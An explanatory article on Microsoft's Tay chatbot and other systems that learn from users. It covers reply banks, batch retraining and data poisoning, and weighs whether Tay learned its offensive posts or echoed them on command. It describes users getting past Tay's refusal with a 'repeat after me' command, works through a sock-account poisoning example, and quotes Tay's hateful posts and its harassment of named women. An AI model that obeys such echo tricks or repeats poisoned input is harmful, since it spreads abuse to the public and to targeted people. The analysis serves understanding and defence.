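# Microsoft's Tay, Meta's BlenderBot 3 and chatbots that learn from live users

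## How can a chatbot learn from the people who talk to it?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Developers usually train one on large collections of text before they release it, but it can also learn from what users type after release. Microsoft and Meta became known for trying this in public. Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Meta, the owner of Facebook, opened BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022 to collect conversations and feedback for later training.

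People often describe Tay and BlenderBot 3 as bots that learned from their users. This can mean several different things, because a user's words can end up in the model's weights, its context, a stored memory, or a bank of replies. Depending on where they end up, they may affect a single conversation for ten minutes or every user for a year.

### Where a user's words end up

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, using numbers called weights that are set during training. The weights also hold the facts the model can produce without looking anything up, which *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, calls "parametric memory". Everyone who uses a given version of a model uses the same weights, so training on one person's messages can affect the responses everyone else gets until the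 developer replaces that version, though one message among millions will usually change very little. The effect is also hard to remove because no single weight corresponds to a single message. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data. Approximate methods may spare the developer from retraining the model from scratch.

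The context is the text a model reads when it writes a reply. It includes the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any material the bot has looked up. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares it to working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text used in training. Anthropic's leading models accept up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of context, roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. What a user types there can completely change the next reply, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and a new conversation starts without it. It directly affects only the replies to that user, but on a public network other people can read them. For example, a bot that follows the instruction "repeat after me" will publish a stranger's words even though its weights haven't changed.

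With stored memory, the software saves notes or past messages outside the model's weights and adds them to the context of later conversations. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down; on Thursday the product inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. The note affects only that user's conversations, but it can last indefinitely. OpenAI's ChatGPT keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, and deleting the chat it came from does not necessarily delete the memory. A developer could also add the same notes to every conversation, which would let one user's message affect the chatbot's conversations with everyone else.

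A reply bank is a database of lines that the bot can send. The clearest example is Cleverbot, a chatbot open to anyone on the web. *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by its maker Existor, explains the method. Suppose the database is empty. A user types "hello", and the program saves it as something one can say at the start of a conversation. It has only one line, so it answers "hello". The user types "how are you?", and the program saves that as something one can say after "hello". From then on, it finds the saved conversation that most closely matches the whole conversation so far and sends what a person said at that point. As long as a line stays in the database, the bot may repeat it word for word to anyone whose conversation resembles the earlier one. The operator can delete a line, which is far simpler than removing its influence from a model's weights.

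Learning from users was an old idea by the time of Tay. Rollo Carpenter conceived of it in 1982 and put it online in 1996 as Jabberwacky, which became Cleverbot in 2006. (Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* gives 1997 for the launch and describes the same method of drawing replies from past conversations.) In January 2016, two months before Microsoft released Tay, Cleverbot's operator, Existor, reported that the bot was receiving between 4 and 7 million interactions a day. It drew its replies from only 279 million of the 7 or 8 billion interactions it had received, partly because of storage and speed. Existor also used filters that largely banned swearing and explicit sexual references. Many of these were handmade lists of phrases, which were more complete in English than in most other languages. So at least one operator already knew that the public would teach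 a bot things it shouldn't repeat, and had a partial remedy.

Microsoft ran a much larger reply bank for XiaoIce, a chatbot it launched in China in May 2014 (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*). By May 2018 the bot had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from its own conversations, and 70% of its replies came from that store. Its developers removed pairs containing personal information or inappropriate content and kept only those that suited the bot's character. They also trained a neural network on the same database to write new replies on subjects the bank did not cover, so a single user's line could be stored in the bank and also affect the network's weights.

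### Online learning and batch retraining

Any learning after release is continual learning, but the timing varies widely. In online learning, the system changes with each new interaction. Cleverbot's basic method is roughly the simplest form of online learning, since a line from one user can appear in the very next reply. In batch retraining, the developer collects interactions over a period, selects among them, and trains a new version. Nothing users type changes the weights until that version is released.

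Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, give a well-documented case of the batch approach. At Facebook's AI laboratory, they built a free fantasy game in which players talked, in character, with bots. The first round's bots had trained only on dialogues written by crowdworkers, who were paid to hold conversations for research. The researchers added 50,982 examples from players' conversations for the second round and another 180,010 for the third. With each round, the retrained models got better at picking the right reply out of twenty on all three sets of test conversations. The bots could choose only among stored lines, which let the researchers check every possible reply for offensive language in advance. Retraining changed only which of these lines a bot chose, so it could not teach a bot to repeat a player's insult.

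The main safety advantage of training in batches is the pause after collection, which gives the developer a chance to check the data before the model learns from it. Vassilev and colleagues point to attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. In both cases, attackers submitted misleading samples and relied on the system to keep updating itself from whatever it received.

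Retraining a chatbot in batches gives developers a chance to check the data first, but they don't always take it. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot that periodically retrains on its own conversations. The researchers deliberately did not inspect or clean the feedback it gathered, which was reasonable because it came from crowdworkers. With feedback from the general public, an unchecked batch would put the same bad data into the weights as continuous updating, just later. Researchers in this area have more often proposed systems that update themselves from live conversation than built them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on a fixed collection of real users' conversations and proposed a continually updating public model as a next step.

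### What a bot can learn from, and why developers want it

Developers want deployment data, meaning conversations and feedback from the people who use a released system, largely because paid data is a poor substitute. Shuster and colleagues argue that crowdworkers talk for money rather than out of interest, so their conversations may not resemble real ones. The game's players, more than 13,000 of them, chose to take part. Each line they wrote cost a fifth as much as a crowdworker's, with all the money spent on advertising the game, and training on their lines did more to keep later players playing. Deployment data can also help keep a model current, because users bring up new subjects every day and a model with fixed weights has no information about subjects that came up after its training ended.

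To learn from conversations, a chatbot needs something to mark what was good in them. One method is imitation, which treats whatever the human said at a given point as the right thing to say there. In the fantasy game, the researchers trained the bots to reproduce the players' lines and never the bots' own, on the assumption that an engaged player writes well even when the bot does not. Hancock and colleagues also found that training a bot on its own lines made it worse. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* that imitation suits conversations in which both sides do the same sort of talking. If the human only asks questions and the bot only answers them, the human never demonstrates a good answer.

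Ratings, such as a thumbs up or down, work for any kind of conversation and take one click. But a thumbs down doesn't show what a better reply would be, so the developer needs an intermediate step. Xu and colleagues, a team at Meta, trained a reward model, a separate model that predicts whether people will judge a reply good or bad. The chatbot writes several candidate replies and the reward model picks one. Alternatively, the developer trains the chatbot further on the replies the reward model picks, so that the chatbot's own weights reflect the preference.

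Written corrections carry more information but take the user more effort. Hancock's chatbot estimated its partner's satisfaction from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, it saved the partner's next line to imitate. If it was below 0.5, it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the answer. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were lines the bot could have used unchanged. The rest were suggestions, lists of options or instructions, such as telling the bot to answer the question about having children. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers for more specific help, such as a better search query when the bot had searched the internet for the wrong thing. Corrections that identified the fault improved the bots more than feedback on the final reply alone.

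Outside research projects, most people don't say what they think of a chatbot's replies. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 messages that users had sent after receiving a reply. About 82% expressed no explicit opinion of the reply, 17% were negative, and roughly 1% were positive. Some of the complaints were unjustified, such as when a user objected to a correct refusal.

Even sincere users can teach a bot to fail. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had simulated users react to small language models' attempts at tasks, then retrained the models each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. In a customer-service test, the customers could not see whether the bot had actually done what they asked. The judge, a separate model that read only their reactions, interpreted those reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were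 failures for which a customer had thanked the bot. In a shopping test, an earlier version of the judge mistook polite ways of giving up for approval, and three of five runs collapsed. The models were tiny and the users were simulated, so the percentages would not carry over to a commercial chatbot, but the same problem might well occur in one.

### Data poisoning

Hostile users make the problem worse because they can choose what they say to change the chatbot in a particular way. Data poisoning means deliberately supplying bad training data to change what a model learns. Developers assume that their training data fairly represents what the system will encounter in use, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes poisoning as an attack on that assumption. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks difficult to carry out in the real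 world because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but a chatbot that learns from the public gives a little of that control to everyone who talks to it.

A small group of users can control what a chatbot learns by sending it many messages. Consider a hypothetical bot that answers a certain question with whichever reply it has received most often. A thousand ordinary users send it one reply each, and 50 coordinated users send it the same hostile sentence 40 times each. The coordinated users are fewer than 5% of the people but supply 2,000 of the 3,000 replies, or 67%, so the bot now gives their sentence to everyone who asks the question.

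Suppose instead that the developer counts at most three replies from each user. The fifty attackers now contribute 150 of 1,150 replies, or 13%. That is a large improvement for a rule that ignores what the replies say. But the bot picks the most common reply, even if it falls short of a majority. If the ordinary users give many different answers and none has more than 100 votes, the hostile sentence still wins with 150. The limit also applies to accounts, and one person can open several. With 334 accounts sending three replies each, the attackers would outvote the thousand ordinary users even if all of those users agreed.

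Models that learn by adjusting their weights do not count sentences this way, so hostile messages making up 13% of the data does not mean a 13% chance of a hostile reply. The number of messages a small group can get into the training data still matters. A developer can cap each user's share, filter messages, or try to identify hostile users and discount their messages, as Meta did in its research for BlenderBot 3.

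Cinà and colleagues and Vassilev and colleagues both cite Microsoft's Tay as a real case of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues state that the bot updated in real time from its conversations, which leaves open whether the updates changed its weights, a reply bank or some form of stored memory. The term "poisoning" fits posts that drew on something Tay had kept from earlier conversations, but not posts in which it repeated a user's sentence on command, because that only required having the sentence in its current context.

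## What happened when Microsoft released Tay?

Microsoft released Tay on Wednesday, 23 March 2016. Its research division and the team behind its Bing search engine had built the bot to study how people converse and to entertain them. People could talk to Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, and CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* also lists Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a flippant 19-year-old American girl to reach Americans aged 18 to 24, the country's main users of mobile chat services.

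### What Microsoft said about Tay

Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", making the experience more personal (quoted in Snopes, 2016). Part of this was ordinary stored memory. CIO reported that the bot would keep a user's nickname, gender, favorite food, ZIP code and relationship status if the user mentioned them, and could build a simple profile that the user could delete. Microsoft could also keep anonymized conversations for up to a year. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, noted on launch day that Microsoft did not explain what kind of AI was behind the bot, so "smarter" could mean anything from remembering one person's nickname to changing how Tay talked to everyone.

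According to Tay's website, Microsoft built the chatbot mainly from public data that it had anonymized, cleaned and filtered, and also used material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

Filtering the source data removes offensive material before release, but it can't stop a bot from repeating what users type to it afterwards. That requires safeguards on what users send and what the bot posts, and Tay had some of these too. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay gave prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had put in a chokehold in 2014. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News, for *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, that Tay also had some filters for vulgarity.

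### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's first post was a drawn-out "hello world", and much of what followed was harmless. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* describes how the bot asked people for selfies, told them it loved them and used ten-year-old slang. When someone asked who had created it, it replied that a team of Microsoft scientists were "what u would call my parents". It could also circle a face in a picture and post a caption over it.

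New America counts more than 96,000 posts by Tay in the 16 hours between its first message and its last. That is an average of 100 a minute, so Microsoft could not have had staff approve each post without greatly slowing the bot down. By 24 March, Tay already had more than 50,000 Twitter followers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016).

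Soon after the launch, people began sending Tay racist and misogynistic remarks. BuzzFeed News describes one user who tried to get an anti-Semitic comment out of the bot. Tay answered that it did not comment on such issues. The user got around this by starting a game of "repeat after me", and the bot posted what the user dictated. Other users got the bot to add a caption to a photograph of Hitler.

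None of this took technical skill, and the method spread. Some users saw the results on Twitter and joined in. Others came from 4chan and 8chan, anonymous message boards where users had told each other that Tay would post almost anything. So the effort was partly organized and partly imitation.

Among other things, Tay denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler and called for a race war. It also abused real people. Ingram (2016) reports in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that it used a sexual insult for Zoe Quinn, a game developer who had already suffered a long campaign of online harassment. New America adds that it joined in the harassment of Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of video games.

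Tay's posts did not express consistent views. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that within 15 hours the bot had called feminism a "cancer" and also posted "i love feminism now". Tay gave different users almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, the harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn. Some journalists suspected that Microsoft's staff had started to script its answers during the day.

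Tay also posted offensive replies to people who weren't trying to provoke them. In a tweet, a writer for MIT Technology Review doubted that Tay could summarize a Wikipedia entry and mentioned that it had failed to choose between Katy Perry's music and Taylor Swift's. Tay replied with a remark about Swift and rape. The exchange contained no echo command, and people still dispute how Tay came to produce such replies.

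### Withdrawal and apology

Shortly after midnight on Thursday, 24 March, Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". That morning Microsoft was deleting many of the offensive posts, but screenshots were already circulating. It also blocked users who had prompted the posts.

Microsoft gave reporters two different explanations that day. It told Business Insider that Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In a statement to Quartz, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and said it had taken the bot offline. The first explanation suggests that Tay had learned to respond inappropriately, while the second fits a bot that followed users' instructions.

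On Friday, 25 March, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, published an apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

Lee also wrote that the team had built in filters, run user studies with varied groups of people and stress-tested the bot under a range of conditions. Once the team was comfortable with how Tay behaved, it wanted a much larger group of users, from whom the AI would "get better and better", and Twitter seemed the logical place to find them. The team had prepared for many kinds of abuse, Lee wrote, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

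The apology did not identify the vulnerability the attackers used. Hobson, a blogger who reproduced much of the apology, took it to be "repeat after me". The guess is reasonable because it matches both the posts and the complaint about "commenting skills", but Microsoft's wording does not confirm it.

A team could easily do all this testing and still miss something so simple. Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience. People who agree to try out a chatbot mostly just chat with it, so their reactions show whether it is fun but reveal much less about what happens when hundreds of strangers compete to get the worst possible sentence out of it. Microsoft evidently considered abuse, since it wrote prepared answers and filters. But the apology doesn't describe the kinds of abuse the team tried, so it is unclear how close the tests came to the attack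 that succeeded.

### The accidental return

Tay's account became public again on Wednesday, 30 March, five days after the apology. It posted a joke about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then began posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Fortune (2016) reports that these posts filled the Twitter feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The posts then stopped, and Microsoft made the account private. According to The Independent's *TayTweets*, Microsoft said it had "inadvertently activated" the bot during testing.

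Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed, probably correctly, that the message was an automatic reply to anyone who wrote to Tay too often, and that the bot had somehow sent it to itself. Each reply would then have counted as another message to Tay and triggered the next one. If so, the loop came from a fixed rule that nobody had tested against the bot's own posts, not from learning or hostile users. Microsoft never relaunched Tay, and released a successor named Zo that December.

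### Why Microsoft expected Tay to succeed

Microsoft's confidence came largely from XiaoIce, the chatbot it had launched in China almost two years earlier. In the apology, Lee wrote that XiaoIce had some 40 million users and presented Tay as a test of whether a similar bot would be as captivating in a very different culture. Spokane Public Radio (2016) had reported the same figure from Microsoft the day before the apology. Vanian's launch-day article reported 15 million users, but only on the social network Weibo. The 40 million figure is plausible for March 2016, since Zhou and colleagues put XiaoIce's active users at 20 million in August 2015 and 150 million a year later.

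XiaoIce had also grown very quickly without a public disaster. Within 72 hours of its launch on 29 May 2014, people had added it to 1.5 million chat groups, and by August 2015 it had held more than 10 billion conversations. Microsoft also had a similar bot in Japan, and BuzzFeed News notes that the company had seen nothing like the attack on Tay in either country. Even so, Microsoft was somewhat cautious. Earlier in March, Lee had told a conference that the company was not ready to use XiaoIce's techniques in Cortana, its voice assistant.

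XiaoIce learned from human conversations, but a user's words had to pass several checks before the bot repeated them to anyone else. Like Cleverbot, it searched a bank of replies. Shum, He and Li (2018) write in *From Eliza to XiaoIce* that Microsoft started this bank with conversations between people on sites such as social networks. In the version that Zhou and colleagues describe, a search could return up to 400 candidates. A ranking program then scored each one for relevance, fit with the conversation, and fit with XiaoIce's character. The developers had trained this program on 50,000 hand-labeled dialogues. The system chose at random among the candidates that scored above a threshold. If a user's message contained improper content, or if no candidate was good enough, the system could instead send a line that staff had written.

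A user who wanted XiaoIce to repeat a racist slogan to others would first have had to get it past the filters on the reply bank. Then another user would have had to say something similar to whatever had come before the slogan, and the slogan would have had to score well against hundreds of other candidates. With Tay, a user could type "repeat after me" and see the slogan posted publicly. This comparison relies on Zhou and colleagues' description of XiaoIce as it was in 2018, and the bot's filters may have been weaker when Microsoft launched Tay two years earlier. But the older version was probably safer in one respect, because it still chose its conversational replies from stored text. XiaoIce's developers added the neural network that writes new replies only in August 2017.

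The developers also built XiaoIce's character around well-behaved users. They labeled the conversations of millions of people for swearing, bullying and inappropriate requests. Most of the people whose conversations contained none of these were young women, so the developers made XiaoIce a sympathetic, good-humored 18-year-old girl. Tay's persona was almost the same age but much more irreverent, which may have invited some of the provocation.

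People also used the two bots in different settings. XiaoIce ran on Weibo, which is public, but also on the messaging services WeChat and QQ, where an offensive reply would reach only one person or group. Many people used it as a companion and had little reason to sabotage it. Santa Clara University's comparison of the two bots quotes a New York Times report that young Chinese people turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken or had lost a job. On Twitter, anyone could see Tay's replies, and an outrageous one brought attention to whoever had provoked it.

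New America also notes that China restricts speech more tightly. This probably discouraged some abuse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Japan has no comparable restrictions and Microsoft's bot there had not had this trouble either. XiaoIce's record doesn't show how much of its success came from its filters, its setting or its users. Its forty million users were good evidence that people enjoyed talking to such a bot, but much weaker evidence about what a few hundred hostile people could do to one in public.

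## Did Tay learn its offensive posts or repeat them on request?

The evidence suggests that users dictated many of Tay's worst posts, probably most of them, and that Tay copied them, although it became the standard example of a chatbot that the public taught to be racist. Tay also posted some offensive replies that nobody had dictated. Those may have come from live learning, but they may equally have come from text that Microsoft put into the bot before release, and no public evidence shows which.

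### What each explanation predicts

An echo command, such as "repeat after me", makes a bot post the user's own words. If all of Tay's offensive posts came from echo commands, Tay was only repeating what someone had just typed, and these exchanges did not change what it said to other users.

Tay may instead have stored users' messages and sent them to other people as replies, as Cleverbot did. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) quotes Dennis Mortensen, who founded a scheduling-assistant company and thought this likely. He reasoned that a bot can discuss today's news only if it draws on what people are writing today, and he believed that Tay's conversations went straight back into the material it used for replies. Ftrain, a writer's website, similarly describes Tay as copying pieces of users' messages into a database of stock phrases and rearranging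 them. Both accounts came from outside Microsoft, and Mortensen inferred his partly from XiaoIce.

Or Microsoft's software may have adjusted Tay's weights as conversations came in, so that enough abuse made abusive replies more likely for everyone.

Tay's offensive posts may also have come from the data Microsoft used to build it. Smerity's *TayAndYou*, a blog post by a machine learning specialist, argues that this data was already toxic and that the bot may not have done any online learning.

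| Explanation | Offensive replies nobody dictated | Other users getting the same words | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo command | None | Only if they dictate them too | Works again unless Microsoft removes the command |
| Stored user messages | Yes, often copied exactly from an earlier user | Yes, in similar conversations | Continue unless Microsoft deletes the messages |
| Updated model | Yes, often in new wording | Similar opinions, less often the same sentence | Continue unless Microsoft restores an older version |
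| Text from before release | Yes, from the first hour | Yes, in similar conversations | Continue unless Microsoft cleans the text and rebuilds the bot |

Tay could have worked in several of these ways at once. For example, it could have repeated a sentence that a user dictated, and the same sentence could have gone into a database or a training set and reappeared later.

### Posts that users dictated

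The Verge searched Tay's posts and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told the bot to repeat. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the blogger Davi Ottenheimer wrote that he had analyzed tens of thousands of the tweets and that the offensive ones were almost always dictated. By his account, a user would type "repeat after me", Tay would reply that it would do its best, the user would type something offensive, and Tay would post it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last message, which made it look unprompted.

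Many accounts of Tay rely on posts shown without the user messages that came before them. For example, *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) includes a post praising Hitler in a table of things Tay wrote while it was learning from people. The table leaves out the user's preceding message, so a reader can't tell whether Tay was following an instruction.

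Ottenheimer's own finding is hard to check because he published only a small, non-random sample and gave no counts. He also claimed, incorrectly, that every objectionable statement began with the command.

Russell Cameron Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, worked out when users found the "repeat after me" command. According to his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the first thread about Tay on 4chan's politics board began at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours the board's users abused the bot more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that this had corrupted it. At about 16:50 someone on Twitter found the command by chance, and five minutes later a user posted instructions on 4chan. If Tay had been learning quickly from abuse, its posts should have become noticeably worse before then. It could still have been learning slowly, since a model might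 need more data before it changed, and Thomas had only the public posts as evidence.

Thomas initially believed that the dictated text also entered Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse it. He soon retracted this because he could not find an example of Tay reusing it. The most useful evidence would be a phrase that one user dictated and Tay later sent to someone else who had not asked for it.

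It isn't clear why Tay had the command. Fortune (2016) describes repetition as a deliberate way to keep people talking, which earlier chatbots such as SmarterChild also used. Thomas thought the command was left over from development and that Microsoft should have caught it in testing. He traced it to ALICE, an open-source chatbot that follows handwritten rules, in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016).

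But his own test of ALICE counts against this. When he typed "repeat after me", ALICE answered with three dots, and a related set of rules had it refuse to play word games. It echoed him only when he typed "repeat this". Ottenheimer nevertheless called Thomas's work "scientific proof". An echo command takes very little code, so Microsoft's developers could easily have written their own.

### Replies that nobody dictated

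The echo command can't explain everything Tay posted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and conceded that Tay wasn't echoing anyone. New America reports that when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up" with a clapping emoji. The Verge found that Tay gave contradictory answers to people who tweeted the name Bruce Jenner at it. Tay praised Caitlyn Jenner as a hero in one answer and denied that she was a real woman in another, and nobody had asked it to repeat either statement.

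Tay could have earned a terrible reputation even if only a very small share of its posts were offensive without being dictated. One in a thousand of its 96,000 posts would be about 96. So Ottenheimer could be right that dictation was almost always the cause of the offensive posts, even though journalists easily found exceptions.

Either learning from trolls or ordinary errors would explain these exceptions. Thomas thought Tay had assembled the Gervais reply from a large body of text in which Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often appeared together. He suggested that a question about whether Gervais was a Christian might have produced the same sentence about Jesus. The Holocaust reply, "It was made up", is a plausible answer to many questions about whether something happened, so a bot that matched replies to the form of a question could have chosen it without any information about the Holocaust.

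Smerity found more direct evidence that Tay's posts originated before its release. One of Tay's wittier replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, so Tay cannot have picked it up from users after launch. Smerity expected most of the replies that had drawn attention, clever or offensive, to be near-exact repeats of older posts, but gave only this one example. Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* also attributes some of the worst posts to the data Tay was built from.

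Smerity assumed that Tay was a neural network that had memorized parts of its training text. A bank of stored replies would explain the copying at least as well, and Microsoft already had one in XiaoIce. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages, called it "a search engine". Nobody has confirmed the commenter's identity, but the description fits. A bank of public tweets would also explain why Tay contradicted itself about Jenner and feminism, since their writers disagreed with one another.

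A conversation can also lead a bot to an offensive reply without changing how it behaves in other conversations. Quartz thought it unclear how much Tay had learned, because users had goaded it into many of the remarks. A 2016 explainer in the AI Incident Database describes Tay's language as coming to match the user's. Goading explains the Gervais reply less convincingly. The Verge calls that conversation unremarkable, although Ottenheimer considered the user an attacker.

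Tay's picture captions didn't require learning either. According to Smerity, the feature that recognized faces had only a few captions to choose from, so a user could keep submitting pictures until a picture and its caption looked dreadful together. Rivas and colleagues mention a photograph of a Nazi leader that Tay captioned "swag alert".

### The case that Tay learned from trolls

Microsoft knew how Tay worked, so its own statements are the best evidence that Tay learned its offensive posts. The company told Business Insider that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and "indicative of the types of interactions" people were having with the bot. That could describe either a model that had absorbed abuse or one that had just repeated it.

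Before the launch, Microsoft researcher Kati London made much the same promise to BuzzFeed News as Tay's website did. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, quotes her more fully as saying that Tay would learn to speak "to you" in a more appropriate and relevant way. Walker concluded that Tay must have drawn on racist remarks when it replied to other people. This doesn't follow, because London was describing better replies to the same person, which Tay could have produced from stored memory.

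Microsoft may also have meant learning that would happen later. Ottenheimer quotes a news report in which a spokeswoman said the company would use whatever Tay learned to "inform future products". In his apology, Lee also said he expected the AI to improve through more interaction, but he gave no timetable. Both remarks are compatible with a plan to collect conversations and retrain in batches. Under such a plan, the trolls' messages would not have affected the weights by the time Tay went offline.

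IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) makes the fullest case that Tay learned its offensive posts. It acknowledges the echo command but argues that Tay also "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. Its only example is the Gervais reply, and it doesn't identify anyone who had told Tay something similar earlier.

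Security researchers who class Tay as a case of data poisoning make the same argument. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states that users skewed Tay's dataset with the echo command and that the bot then repeated hateful language to innocent people. An earlier version of the entry, on the catalogue's *Case Studies Page*, cites only Microsoft's apology and the IEEE Spectrum article, so the catalogue does not seem to add independent evidence. The classification also depends on the point in dispute, because an echoed sentence counts as poisoning only if Tay kept it and used it again.

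Some writers have also stated guesses about Tay as facts. PCWorld, reporting on Lee's apology, said he had not explained the attack but that "many believe" Tay learned the phrases users told it to repeat. Rivas and colleagues later made the same claim in almost the same words, but left out "many believe". They also state that the model trained itself on every new conversation, citing an academic article about Tay rather than a technical description from Microsoft. They observe that Tay quickly picked up abbreviations such as "ppl", but this is also weak evidence that it learned from users, because Microsoft had built it to write like a teenager.

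Live learning can make a chatbot racist. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot began making casually racist remarks a day or two after going online. The developer used the logs to trace the remarks to one particularly hostile user. Months later, with no reset, the bot had improved but still made such remarks occasionally. Microsoft could have run the same check by searching Tay's logs for the first appearance of each offensive phrase.

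### What Microsoft left undisclosed

Microsoft never published such an analysis. It declined to give details of how it had written Tay's algorithm, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Lee's apology mentioned a "vulnerability" without naming it. CNN (2016) and the blogger Hobson both took this to be "repeat after me", which is probably right. Microsoft has not explained whether conversations changed Tay's weights or whether Tay could reuse one user's messages as replies to another. People still argue from screenshots partly because Microsoft deleted many of the worst posts.

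Tay gave several users nearly identical replies about Gamergate. This could mean the messages were stored, but trolls are unlikely to have supplied them, because the replies condemned Gamergate. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) raised the possibility that Microsoft was editing Tay's answers, while Thomas thought the company had written a rule for the subject. Some users believed Microsoft was editing the answers and protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. If staff did step in, their edits, rather than learning, might explain a change in Tay's opinions during the day.

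Tay's accidental return on 30 March might have helped to show whether it had learned its offensive posts or repeated them on request, since a corrupted model or database could have gone on producing racist posts. The posts that drew attention that day were a joke about cannabis and the repeated request to slow down. This fits an echo command slightly better than lasting damage. But it is weak evidence, because Microsoft could have deleted data, restored an older version or added filters in the previous six days, and the bot spent much of its return stuck in a loop.

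### What would have prevented the posts

Microsoft could have prevented the posts that users dictated, and therefore much of the scandal, by removing the command that made Tay repeat a user's words. That would not have stopped Tay from reusing any abusive messages it had stored as possible replies. To prevent that, Microsoft would have had to screen users' messages before storing them and delete any abusive ones the screening missed.

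If Tay's model was updating itself, deleting the messages would have been too late. Microsoft would have had to restore a version from before the attack and check new conversations before training on them. If the offensive replies came from the tweets used to build Tay, switching off all learning from users would not have fixed the problem. Microsoft would have had to clean the original data and test the bot on subjects such as the Holocaust before release.

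Checking Tay's posts before they went out would have helped in every case. Fortune reported that Microsoft had apparently not used automated filters for racist labels and common expletives, although BuzzFeed's sources mentioned some filters for vulgarity. Smerity was certain that even a swearing filter would have flagged most of the worst posts. Such a filter would have missed "It was made up", which contains no offensive word and is objectionable only because of the question it answered.

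## Who was responsible for what Tay posted?

Microsoft was mainly responsible for Tay's posts because it built the bot, released it on Twitter and let it post without anyone checking. Users who dictated abuse to Tay share the blame for those posts. Several scholars reached similar conclusions, but some of their arguments assume that Tay learned its offensive posts, which nobody has established.

A person can help cause a post without deserving blame for it, as when someone asks Tay an innocent question and sets off an offensive reply. A company may have a duty to apologize and repair the harm even when none of its staff was careless.

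### The users

Much of the press blamed the users. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analyzed 56 news stories from outlets widely read in Spain. Of these, 40% held Twitter users responsible and 17% held Microsoft responsible. A third treated Tay itself as a victim, in some cases as a "baby robot", while only 12% counted women or ethnic and religious minorities among those harmed. The researchers argue that this coverage served Microsoft by repeating its account of an attack. But their sample starts in April 2016, so it misses the first week of reporting.

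The case for blaming users is strongest for the posts they dictated. Someone who typed a slur after "repeat after me" chose the words, expected Tay to post them and usually wanted others to see them. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues argue that users should be held responsible for their own messages but not for Tay's. That seems too lenient for dictated posts, because a user who dictated an insult published it almost as directly as if they had posted it themselves.

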